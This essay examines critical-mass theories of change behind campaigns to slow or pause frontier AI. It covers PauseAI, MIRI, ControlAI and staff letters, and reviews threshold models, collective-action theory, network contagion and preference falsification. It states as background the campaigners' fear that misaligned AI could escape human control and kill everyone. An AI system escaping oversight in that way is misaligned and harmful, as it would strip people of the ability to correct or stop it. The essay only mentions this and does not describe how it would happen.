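# Critical-mass theories of change for transformative technology

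## The argument that enough informed people can steer a technology

Many people who want to change the course of a powerful technology argue that if enough people understood it, their combined influence would change what companies and governments build. Opponents of the slave trade and of nuclear weapons made similar arguments. In the past few years the argument has spread among people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control, and several organisations have published it as their strategy.

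Campaigners call such a strategy a theory of change, meaning a stated chain of causes that should lead from what a group does to the result it wants. A food bank's chain has one or two links (collect food, hand it out). A group that wants to halt a worldwide industry needs many more links, and the result depends on all of them.

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Max_Daniel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same standard to AI: "impacts at least as consequential as the Industrial Revolution". The campaigns described below target frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The campaigns ask these developers for restraint, which covers slowing, pausing, limiting or forgoing a technology that somebody could build.

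### Critical mass, in physics and among people

The phrase "critical mass" comes from nuclear physics. When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it typically releases two or three neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus or escape through the surface of the lump of uranium. The reaction grows by itself if each splitting causes more than one new splitting on average, and dies out if the average is below one. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes and the average rises. The critical mass is the mass at which the average reaches one, roughly 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235.

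Now put people in place of neutrons. A campaign informs 100 people, each of them brings in *r* others on average, and each newcomer does the same. The first round adds 100*r* people, the second 100*r*², and so on. When *r* is below 1 the total settles at

100 + 100*r* + 100*r*² + … = 100 / (1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.5 the campaign ends with 200 people, at 0.9 with 1,000 and at 0.99 with 10,000. When *r* is above 1 the sum has no limit. At *r* = 1.1 the total passes 1,800 after ten rounds and 128,000 after fifty, and growth slows only when the campaign starts to run out of new people to reach.

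The calculation also exposes a gap in the metaphor. If *r* stays at 0.9, a campaign that doubles its seed to 200 people ends with 2,000, twice as many as before, but is no closer to growing by itself. A larger group can sustain its own growth only if *r* rises with the group's size, just as the neutron average rises with the size of the lump. This might happen if each person has a threshold, meaning the number or share of others who must speak up before they will. In the social sense, then, critical mass is the number or share of participants beyond which a change continues without further outside push.

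### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. Influence rises sharply beyond some number of people. Below that number the effect fades when the campaign stops; above it the change carries on.
2. Informing people adds to that number. This can fail even when the information is correct. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on communicating AI risk, lists three obstacles: people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with information that lacks a personal point of reference.
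3. Informed people act. They vote, write, march, sign or resign, usually at some cost to themselves.
4. Their action reaches those who decide, with enough weight to count against the pressures on the other side.
5. The decisions change in the intended direction and in time. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom the AI newsletter Transformer quotes in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, doubts the direction: he expects a mass movement to end up behind misguided proposals. On timing, the same article recalls that British abolitionists needed two decades to get from their founding committee of 1787 to the Act of 1807 against the slave trade.

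The argument holds only if all five premises hold, so doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about one chance in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Whom the argument wants informed

#### The public

PauseAI, a campaign network that Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until developers can proceed safely and under democratic control. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two routes to a halt, a treaty or a stop at one of the few firms on which nearly all AI training depends (Nvidia, which designs the chips, TSMC, which makes them, or ASML, which supplies the lithography machines). PauseAI does not expect any country to stop alone, because each fears losing the race. In PauseAI's account of the treaty route, volunteers first protest,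 publish and write to politicians, and "the larger our group is, the more we can do." Public awareness and support then grow, politicians come to feel responsible, and a small group of countries opens negotiations that others join.

In the same document, PauseAI says that most people already want AI slowed down and that most AI researchers think the control problem is real. If that is right, giving the public more information will not fix what is failing. PauseAI thinks the core problem is that politicians lack information and have not absorbed the danger emotionally.

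By 2026 its leaders had a different diagnosis, which da Rui and Fournes (PauseAI's chief executive) set out more fully in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They describe a conference in Brussels at which Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with their position and asked for more public support. She had the information but, on their reading, lacked a constituency of voters who care about the issue and will remember it at an election. One politician's remark is weak evidence, but it makes the argument depend less on premise 2 and more on premises 3 and 4.

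They list five conditions for a pause:

- a public mandate that makes signing a treaty politically rewarding
- a consensus among elites that pausing is the responsible course
- political will in several major powers
- a technical framework ready for use
- the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action

PauseAI claims to work mainly on the mandate, the political will and the readiness for events, and leaves the other two mostly to experts and policy organisations. Da Rui and Fournes also offer a mechanism for premise 1. A politician who voices an unusual worry alone takes all the blame if it proves mistaken, but shares the blame if many others have openly voiced it too. Each open supporter therefore lowers the risk for the next, which is the rising *r* that the nuclear comparison requires.

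Some groups inform the public and others organise it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an eight-week fellowship that required online creators to devote 60 per cent of their content to AI's effects on society. PauseAI's British branch leaves mass communication to others and wants to turn "loose public concern into a focused political force" (*One year of PauseAI UK*).

#### Experts and staff

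A much smaller group might be enough if its members do the building. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that creating anything new takes many people, so "all it takes is a small number of committed employees to influence development". Premise 4 is easier to meet here, because staff can press their own leadership directly. The same article acknowledges that a single employee probably can't stop a release, that leaders control budgets of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars for one model, and that when people resign in frustration, others take their places, often with similar ideas. Replacement is the most serious of these limits, because it suggests that the critical number depends on how many qualified people would refuse the vacant jobs as well as on how many object. Staff did act in large numbers in July 2026, when a call for the ability to pace AI development drew 1,224 signatures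 from employees of frontier developers, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

A related hope is that the research profession as a whole will come to agree about the danger. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a machine-learning professor recalls waiting for a "sea change and consensus" among colleagues about the risk of extinction. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's main textbook, began speaking out in 2013, but researchers around the professor dismissed him as a representative of an outdated school. By 2016 they were polite but still uninterested. Serious worry spread only in 2021 and 2022, which the professor attributes to how well large language models had begun to work. This is one person's memory, but it carries some weight because the professor had spent about a decade trying to persuade colleagues by argument and had good reason to credit that effort instead.

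#### The people who decide

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that turned from technical work towards policy and communications, stated this version most starkly. MIRI (2024) wrote in its communications strategy that policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if they come to understand this central truth", which is that misaligned AI systems smarter than humans would kill everyone. This rules out getting such laws through ordinary political compromise. It also makes the bolder claim that policymakers who understand the danger will act, though Bricmont's reply in Brussels suggests some will not. MIRI hedges in practice, since it also wants to reach policy advisers, technical experts and the general public.

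The campaign group ControlAI proposes to brief "every relevant person in the democratic process", including civil servants and journalists, and to ask each for a public stance. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* reports that in a pilot lasting under three months, more than 20 British parliamentarians gave public support, over one in three of those it briefed. That is a high rate for a declaration that required no sacrifice, but it does not show how many would take political risks to act on it.

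A post from mid-2026, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, puts a number on the circle. Its author runs a think tank that briefs officials, and declares the interest. The target is a large fraction of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers worldwide, whom the author sorts into four levels:

| Level | State of the policymaker |
|---|---|
| 0 | Aware that serious people think there is a big problem |
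| 1 | Convinced of the risk |
| 2 | Actively pushing for safety |
| 3 | Pushing for it even alone or at some cost |

By the post's count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number was doubling every five and a half months. The author places those discussions at Level 0 or 1 and counts roughly three members at Level 3. The measured growth therefore relates to premise 2, and the evidence for premise 3 is limited to those few members at Level 3.

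The post also answers an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, who warns that raising awareness without concrete proposals can intensify the AI race and inspire new AI companies, as happened with OpenAI. The author replies that campaigners now have concrete requests. This only partly answers the objection, because an official who accepts that AI is powerful may still conclude that the country needs its own. The author reports a similar response in Europe after Anthropic's model Mythos drew official attention in 2026, with a push for sovereignty and safety apparently a lower priority.

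### Arguments that resemble it

Some statements that sound like the critical-mass argument claim only that every additional person helps equally. MIRI's statement that regulation becomes more likely the more the public calls for it does not depend on a threshold, and neither does PauseAI's line about larger groups. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to fund a campaign, because a campaign that gets halfway has half the effect if each person helps equally, but may have almost none if there is a critical mass. Evidence that advocacy does some good therefore does not establish premise 1.

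A related theory holds that good advice to one decision-maker is enough. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues against relying on Donald Trump, the obvious candidate, because campaigners cannot reach him directly and a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers'. A law also needs other people to draft it, give it priority and enforce it. Policy that begins with expert advice can also be reversed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI came out of expert work inside government, and, as Transformer notes, the Trump administration rescinded it. Still, advice to a few people has sometimes been enough. Da Rui and Fournes concede that the moratorium on human cloning came about without a strong constituency behind it, but argue that the incentives to continue are far stronger for AI.

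The rival view hardest to separate from this argument is that accidents, not people, change policy. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that "without a warning shot, humans tend not to act." Aviation and nuclear power fit the pattern, since strict safety rules followed crashes and the accident at Three Mile Island. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counters this view by citing the campaigner Holly Elmore, who sets three requirements for an event to change a mind. The event must show something the person already believed would prove danger, be recognisable as that thing, and point to an obvious next step. The post's test case is the model Mythos, which helped make cyberattacks a live concern in the author's meetings with ministerial staff, but the conversation went no further.

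On this account, an event briefly raises *r*, and informed people who are prepared act before it falls. But advocates themselves attribute more to events than to informed people. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that PauseAI's British branch expects "AI progress itself" to be the main driver of its growth, and the professor's account of researchers in 2021 and 2022 supports the same view. If they are right, informing people is mainly preparation for events that campaigners do not control, which is a weaker claim than the one in the five premises.

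### What would test each premise

Laboratory experiments and formal models can test premise 1 separately, though the experiments involve small stakes and the models simplify how people behave. Historical cases have real stakes but depend on all five premises at once, so when an effort fails, it is rarely clear which premise was wrong. If premise 1 is false, the other four still describe ordinary campaigning, in which each new supporter helps a little.

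| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Influence rises sharply beyond some number | Threshold models; experiments on committed minorities; the data behind the figures of 10, 25 and 3.5 per cent | Effects that grow only in step with numbers, or thresholds too variable to plan around |
| 2. Informing people adds to that number | Surveys and campaign results on AI | Concern that follows new products and incidents whatever campaigners do |
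| 3. Informed people act | Research on hidden opinions, common knowledge and conditional pledges; protests; the conduct of AI company staff | Wide concern with little action, even where acting is cheap |
| 4. Action reaches those who decide | Studies of who controls AI development and what they respond to | Decisions that stay out of reach of voters and employees |
| 5. Decisions change as intended and in time | Scientists who tried to restrain their own fields; movements against technologies and the slave trade; the record of AI companies in 2026 | Restraint that came too late, lapsed, or moved the work elsewhere |

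## Thresholds and chain reactions

Premise 1 requires each recruit to make the next one easier to win. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) worked out when this happens and when it stalls. He studied choices between two options, such as striking or staying at work, whose drawbacks depend on how many others have already chosen each one. Police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a large riot than in a small one, so the risk of joining falls as the riot grows. In his model, a person reaches their threshold when enough others have joined that the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks.

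### A crowd of 100

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one person is rioting, and so on up to 99. When the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines the newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, although the two crowds are almost identical.

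Average opinion therefore predicts little about collective action. PauseAI's claim that most people already want AI slowed down may well be true, but a chain of public action also needs someone willing to act first, someone willing to join after one person has acted, and no large gap between the thresholds of the people who would follow. A survey that reports only the average would not show such a gap.

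The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose thresholds are *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who are acting at time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

If 60 per cent are acting now, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less acts next. The process stops at an equilibrium, a share *r* for which *F*(*r*) = *r*.

A crowd with exactly one person at every threshold is contrived, so Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. He fixed the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely thresholds spread around the average. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just past that point, it jumps to nearly 100. A wider spread puts more people at very low thresholds, and there are now enough of them to set off the large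 group with thresholds near the average.

Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose that thresholds in a whole city are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. By Granovetter's calculation, 37 per cent of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of zero, so no riot starts. Another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody who would join a single rioter, so the riot stops there. About half the crowds therefore fail at once, and they differ from the others only in who happened to turn up. Lessons drawn from successful movements may be unreliable for this reason, because failed movements may have done the same things.

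### Stable and unstable equilibria

Granovetter adapted the idea of a threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling's earlier work on residential segregation, and Schelling published a closely related analysis in 1978. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling applied it to applause, jaywalking and attendance at faculty seminars, among other things. His main finding was that the same population can have more than one equilibrium. For example, a seminar in the same department might survive for years with either 5 regulars or 40, with no difference in people's preferences.

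At a stable equilibrium, small disturbances fade. If a few extra people turn up, they drift away again, and if a few stay away, they return. At an unstable equilibrium, a small disturbance in either direction grows.

Granovetter's bell-shaped crowd shows both kinds, provided that people can leave as well as join. With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, his equation gives stable equilibria at about 1 person and at 100, and an unstable one a little above 14. If an organiser persuades 10 people to come out for the first round, whatever their thresholds, and then does nothing more, the numbers in the following rounds are 7, 3, 2 and 1. If the organiser starts with 15, they are 16, 18, 24, 47 and 99.

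The unstable equilibrium is the critical mass in the sense of premise 1, and here five more people at the start change the outcome from almost nobody joining to everybody joining. But the figure of 14 applies only to this distribution. When the standard deviation is 13, there is no critical mass to reach, and the crowd grows to full size without any organiser. Any percentage that campaigners take from one population or experiment may therefore not apply to another.

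A campaign would struggle to work out its critical mass in advance, because thresholds are hard to measure before people act and they change with the situation. A person's threshold for signing a petition, for example, is a poor guide to their threshold for resigning. Hidden opinions make the task harder, since people cannot respond to supporters they do not know about. Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier to get round the problem, using records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. In 18 villages, Dozier related each woman's threshold, inferred from the order of adoption, to her characteristics, then used the results to predict adoption in the other five. The threshold model predicted far better than standard methods where the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse where they explained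 less. Granovetter warns that Dozier could not have measured some of these characteristics in advance. A campaign on AI also has no comparable set of earlier cases to learn from.

### Who pays for the start

Threshold models assume that some people will act alone. For Centola (2013), the main problem for critical-mass theory is explaining where these people come from, since nobody has much incentive to take part until others have.

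The classic statement of the difficulty is Mancur Olson's book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It deals with collective goods, which nobody can withhold from any member of the group. Clean air is one, and protection from a dangerous technology would be another. Since members benefit whether or not they helped, each does best by leaving the work to others, which economists call free riding. Olson concluded that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless someone rewards those who help or punishes those who do not. He expected large groups to do worst, because one person's contribution to a large group makes no noticeable difference.

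Experiments soon showed that Olson's prediction was too strong. Oliver and Marwell recall in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* that Marwell asked high-school students to pay into a fund, which he doubled and shared equally among everyone, including those who hadn't contributed. Under such a rule, a student in a group of 100 would get back two cents for each dollar they paid in. The students still gave substantial amounts, though less than would have been best for the group. Economics graduate students were the only subjects who behaved as Olson predicted. The stakes were small, however, so people's generosity with a few dollars may not extend to decisions about their careers.

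Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, gave a more general answer to Olson. They argued that collective action depends on how much each successive contribution achieves, and illustrated this with residents who phone city hall about a pothole.

| Calls made | Chance of repair, middle-class area | Calls made | Chance of repair, poor area with little influence |
|---|---|---|---|
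| 1 | 40% | 20 | 1% |
| 2 | 70% | 40 | 10% |
| 6 | 90% | 60 | 90% |

Let *P*(*r*) be the chance of success once people have contributed *r* units of money or effort, *V* the value of success to one person, and *k* the cost of a unit. Someone who contributes *r* units alone gains

*V* × *P*(*r*) − *k* × *r*

so a further unit is worth giving only if it raises the chance of success by more than *k*/*V*. In the middle-class area the early calls pass this test and the later ones fail it. A few residents phone, the rest hold back, and the hole probably gets fixed. In the poor area the first call achieves almost nothing, so nobody makes it, even though 60 calls would very likely succeed. Free riding is not the obstacle there, because nobody has started anything that others could ride on.

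Money works the same way in the longer example from Oliver and colleagues, a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is due to close. Owners stand to lose an average of $20,000 each, and $100,000 of legal work would certainly save the school, so the neighbourhood as a whole would gain 200 times what it spent. But suppose early spending achieves little, and an owner called Jones has $30,000 at stake and $10,000 to give. On one of the slow-starting curves they simulated, his $10,000 raises the chance of success by 1.56 percentage points. That is worth $468 to him, so he would lose $9,532. He would need more than about $641,000 at stake to gain by going first. A developer who owns 50 of the houses and stands to lose $1 million could pay the entire $100,000 and still come out $900,000 ahead.

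For Oliver and colleagues, the critical mass is a small set of contributors, like the developer, who have far more at stake than the typical member or far more to give. Its size has no fixed relation to the size of the population. A group of identical people has no critical mass, however large it is. Resources can also matter more than interest. In the slow-starting simulations, a rich person with a moderate interest often found it worthwhile to contribute when a poorer person with a stronger interest did not.

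What this critical mass does depends on how much early contributions achieve compared with later ones. If early contributions achieve little, the critical mass makes them anyway, until others find it worthwhile to join and participation grows rapidly. It plays a different role when early contributions achieve the most, providing the good itself while everyone else benefits without contributing. Oliver and Marwell later complained that some readers had treated the critical mass as a threshold in general, although it works that way only in the first case. They even wrote that "there are no general principles of collective action".

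When early contributions bring quick returns, the keenest people go first and use up their resources on basic tasks that less committed members would also have done, leaving nobody for the harder tasks. In the simulations, this order of giving cut total contributions by as much as 20 to 30 per cent compared with the best order, in which the least interested give first. A donor who offers to match other people's gifts is trying to produce that better order.

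When early returns are low, the owners can start without a rich patron in two ways. Jones might be confident that his $10,000 will prompt others to give the remaining $90,000, in which case he expects to come out $20,000 ahead. Or the owners can agree that everyone pays or nobody does. If the agreement covers the full $100,000, Jones needs only $10,000 at stake, instead of $641,000, to make his share worthwhile.

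Oliver and Marwell (1988) qualify Olson's worry about large groups in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*. They argue that larger groups act less often if the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it. If the cost hardly changes, larger groups should act more often, because they have more resources and are more likely to include people with unusually high interest and resources. Campaigning for a law costs about the same whether it protects one million people or fifty million, so causes that affect a very large number of people have an advantage.

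A campaign for a worldwide halt to AI development will probably achieve little at first, since a half-negotiated treaty restrains nobody. If so, it depends on funders and organisers who will keep working for years without much result, and mild concern among millions of people cannot replace them. Smaller goals, such as a parliamentary hearing, may be more like getting a pothole fixed in a middle-class neighbourhood, where the first few complaints make the most difference.

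### Why connections matter

The examples so far assume that people respond equally to everyone in the crowd. In practice they mostly respond to those they know, which can change who joins. Granovetter considers someone with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd where 48 of 100 have joined, among them 15 of that person's 20 friends. If a friend's example counts twice as much as a stranger's, the weighted share who have joined is 52.5 per cent, so the person joins. In his simulations, friendships rarely brought the crowd with the missing threshold above ten rioters. In the crowd where everyone had rioted, friendships usually broke the chain reaction, and the most common result was a single rioter.

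Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, asked which patterns of connection let a behaviour spread. A cold or a football score is a simple contagion, which one contact can pass on. A complex contagion needs contact with at least two different people who have already taken it up, so repeated contact with one of them is not enough. Centola and Macy suggest four reasons why demanding, risky or disputed behaviour is often a complex contagion. Joining may be worthwhile only once others have contributed, a claim is more credible from several sources, friends' participation makes a cause look legitimate, and emotion builds up in gatherings.

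In the model, people form a ring, each linked to the two nearest neighbours on either side. News can reach the far side through a single tie across the ring. A behaviour that people adopt only after two of their contacts have done so needs three ties between the same two neighbourhoods. The first person to adopt it on the far side needs two of those ties, and the next needs only the third, because the first adopter counts as the other contact. In general, a behaviour that requires *a* contacts needs *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, or six for three contacts and ten for four. Ties that form at random almost never fall into this pattern.

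Centola and Macy then simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours, and replaced more and more local ties with random long-distance ones. A modest number of random ties could speed up the spread. But once about 10 per cent of ties were random, a behaviour that required two contacts almost completely stopped spreading. With three contacts, the limit was about 3 per cent. In every run, the behaviour reached either at least 99 per cent of the population or less than 1 per cent.

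This means that informing people and moving them to act are different tasks for a campaign. A popular video can tell millions of strangers about a danger, but few of them will know two people who have done anything about it. Members of workplaces, congregations and local groups are more likely to, because their social circles overlap. The evidence is mostly theoretical, though. In 2007 Centola and Macy knew of no study that had directly tested whether such behaviour needs these wide bridges between groups.

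Recruiting well-connected people did little to solve the problem in Centola and Macy's simulations. Someone with hundreds of contacts hears about a new cause early but also sees hundreds of people who have not joined. Even if that person joins, contacts who need two examples before joining still need another.

Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tested more directly how much influential people matter. In their basic simulation, each person influences a number of randomly chosen others and adopts an idea once a large enough share of the people who influence them has adopted it. Watts and Dodds compared cascades started by a single person in the top 10 per cent for influence with cascades started by a single average person. Under most conditions, the influential starters did only modestly better.

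A large cascade needs a group of people who will each adopt as soon as one of their contacts has, with enough of them connected to one another that their network runs through the whole population. Watts and Dodds call this group the critical mass. An average person can often activate it, and everyone else then follows. Without it, even the best-connected person spreads an idea little further than their own circle. In Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced*, Dodds compares the spread of ideas to a forest fire, where the dryness of the wood matters more than the size of the match. Influential people's ideas did travel much further in a few networks, but the researchers thought these networks unlikely to resemble the real world.

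The result is narrower than popular accounts suggest. The influential people in the simulations are ordinary individuals with many personal followers. Watts and Dodds explicitly exclude heads of government, chief executives and media figures such as Oprah Winfrey. Their work gives reason to doubt that a campaign should concentrate on popular individuals in each community. It has little bearing on MIRI's or ControlAI's focus on policymakers, whose power comes from their office.

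### People who would never join

Many people will not march, sign or resign no matter how many others do, and Granovetter assigns them a threshold of 100 per cent. He accepts that his model would in effect be false for a population in which most thresholds are 0 or 100 per cent, because few people would be responding to others. The harder test of the model is a population in which many people never join but the rest do respond to one another.

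In the crowd of 100, the outcome depends on which people refuse to join no matter how many others do. If the 40 people with the highest thresholds refuse, the other 60 still join. If only the person with threshold 3 refuses, the chain stops at three people.

Bell-shaped crowds are less brittle. Take the one with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, and suppose that a share *n* of people, spread evenly through it, will never join. The rule becomes *r*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *n*) × *F*(*r*(*t*)), which gives these results:

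| Share who never join | Share needed to tip the crowd | Share who end up joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 100% |
| 20% | 17% | 80% |
| 40% | 21% | 60% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | No tipping point | Under 1% |

As more people refuse, the critical mass rises and the ceiling falls, until the two meet when about 58 per cent of this crowd refuse. Beyond that, no initial effort lasts. If organisers bring out all 40 willing people in the bottom row, those with thresholds above 40 go home. Turnout then falls below other people's thresholds, so they leave too, and the crowd shrinks to almost nobody. The percentages depend on an invented distribution, but the example shows how a campaign could win over every persuadable person for a day and still collapse.

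Networks make refusal a bigger obstacle to spread. On Centola and Macy's ring, one person who never joins stops a behaviour that requires two participating contacts from spreading further in that direction, because the next person has only one. The behaviour can still reach everyone else from the other direction, but a second refuser on the other side of the starting group confines it to the people between the two. News would get past both refusers because it needs only one contact to spread. A less regular network offers more routes around refusers, but where people respond to the share of their contacts who have joined, each refuser also counts against joining.

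Refusal matters much less if a few people can produce the result. The developer saves the school even if the other 950 homes contribute nothing. But Oliver and colleagues include only people who want the collective good in the group, and set aside anyone who would gain from the school's closure. With AI, many people are in that position, including investors, company staff and governments that expect to benefit from faster development. They can spend money and effort to make the campaign less likely to succeed, which the 1985 model does not cover.

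Restraint also differs from a legal fund because a fund needs enough contributors, whereas a halt to frontier development can fail if one capable developer carries on. Oliver and Marwell recall Oliver's 1980 argument that rewards work better when a small group can provide a good for everyone, and punishments work better when everyone has to cooperate. A campaign could therefore succeed even if many members of the public refused to join, as long as enough others did to win a law, but it would need enforcement against companies and states that refused to stop.

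## Hidden opinions, common knowledge and conditional pledges

Many supporters of a cause keep quiet about it. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) used this fact to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised even their leaders, although historians later found plenty of causes. He argued that people who dislike a government hide their opinion while the opposition looks weak, so a government can seem secure even when most of its subjects want it gone.

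### Why revolutions come as a surprise

Suppose a country has a government and one opposition party. Each person has a private view *x*, from 0 (fully with the government) to 1 (fully with the opposition), and a guess *S* at the share of people who will openly back the opposition. Kuran assumes that nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so people choose sides for personal reasons. They gain company and rewards from a well-supported side, and they pay a psychological price for professing a view they do not hold. A person openly joins the opposition when

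*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

*F* is the reward for siding with the opposition and *f* is the reward for siding with the government. Each grows with that side's support. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private view. When *S* is low, even convinced opponents may stay quiet, and their silence confirms everyone's low guess.

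In one of Kuran's examples, the tipping point is 20 per cent. Open opposition shrinks to nothing if people expect less than that, and grows until everyone has joined if they expect more. Kuran then shifts private opinion so that a fifth of the population agrees with the opposition completely. The tipping point falls to 15 per cent, but still nobody speaks up. In a different example, with weaker private opposition, no level of expected support can start a revolution. If people expect 70 per cent to join, for instance, only 20 per cent want to, and support falls back to zero.

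This matters for premise 2, because informing people about a danger mostly changes their private views. In Kuran's model, such a change can bring the tipping point closer but can't set off a revolution by itself. A revolution starts only if people come to expect more others to speak out, or if the rewards and penalties for speaking change.

Kuran's most detailed case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, the CIA concluded in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. Kuran thinks the Shah contributed to his own fall by giving the press more freedom, which let people discover how many others shared their complaints.

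Communist governments across Eastern Europe collapsed the year Kuran's paper appeared, and he soon explained their fall in the same way. Outsiders had not anticipated the collapse either. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, 6 per cent of West Germans in 1989 absolutely expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future, and another 17 per cent thought it probable. East and West Germany united in October 1990.

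Scholars disagree about what the East German protesters expected. In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern used a 1990 survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents to argue that protesters had overestimated their chances. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann called the survey data inadequate, and Opp replied that they revealed more about protesters' attitudes than her formal model did. The survey's timing is a weakness, since people who had just won may have remembered being more confident than they were. But the overconfidence may also have been real and useful, because some people had to protest before others would join.

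Kuran's own evidence has a similar problem, because some of what he cites to show hidden discontent in Iran comes from accounts people gave after the revolution, when, as he notes, it was prudent to exaggerate one's part in it. In remarks that Persuasion published, he also applies the idea to Brexit and Donald Trump's election, although voters in a secret ballot don't need anyone else to go first. The theory is also hard to test in advance, because a calm country might be close to revolution or nowhere near it. Campaigners who see little public support for their cause therefore have no reason to assume that a hidden majority exists.

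### Knowing what others know

Finding out that others agree may still not be enough. Suppose ten engineers each privately want their company to delay a product, but each will say so at the next meeting only if at least five colleagues do too. At first each thinks the others disagree, so nobody speaks.

Suppose a survey firm sends each of the ten engineers a private message reporting that all ten want a delay. Each then knows what the others think, but not whether they have read the message. An engineer who suspects that the others still think they are alone in this will expect them to stay silent, and will stay silent too.

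If the manager instead reads the result aloud to all ten, it becomes common knowledge: each engineer knows the result, knows that the others know it, knows that they know this about one another, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in his book *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help people coordinate for this reason, since everyone in the audience can see the rest of the audience watching. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

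Common knowledge of opinions still doesn't guarantee action. If all ten engineers expect the others to say nothing, none of them gains by speaking. They also need a reason to expect the others to speak, such as an agreed time to do it or a promise.

### Correcting people's guesses about each other

The best evidence on what happens when people learn that others agree with them comes from Saudi Arabia. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the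 room had agreed.

The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figures for their group. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who saw no figures, 23 per cent chose the service, and seeing the figures raised this by 9 percentage points. The whole effect came from men who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again and reached about three-quarters of them. They reported these results, together with those of a second experiment in which a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between working from home and a better-paid version of the same job outside it:

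| Outcome | Without the true figures | With the true figures |
|---|---|---|
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Woman chose the job outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Woman turned up to do it | 15% | 26% |

The men who saw the true figures still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support months later. But the study found no significant rise in the number of wives working outside the home, and it was too small to rule one out. The results for wives also rely on their husbands' reports.

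The researchers worried that men might have given the answer they thought was expected, so in a national survey of about 1,500 men they also used a method that hides each person's answer. Support was 80 per cent with this method and 82 per cent without it. The wording of the question may matter more. In a later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns when the questions concerned effects on the family. A campaign on AI could face the same problem if people misjudge support for "slowing down" but not for a specific law.

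The men in Riyadh saw the figures privately, so the experiment did not create common knowledge. This was not necessary, because a man can sign his wife up whether or not his neighbours do the same. The result applies more directly to individual acts, such as writing to a politician, than to acts that work only if others join in.

Climate change is closer to the second kind. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine per cent said yes. When asked what share of people in their country would do the same, they guessed 43 per cent on average, and the average guess was too low in every country.

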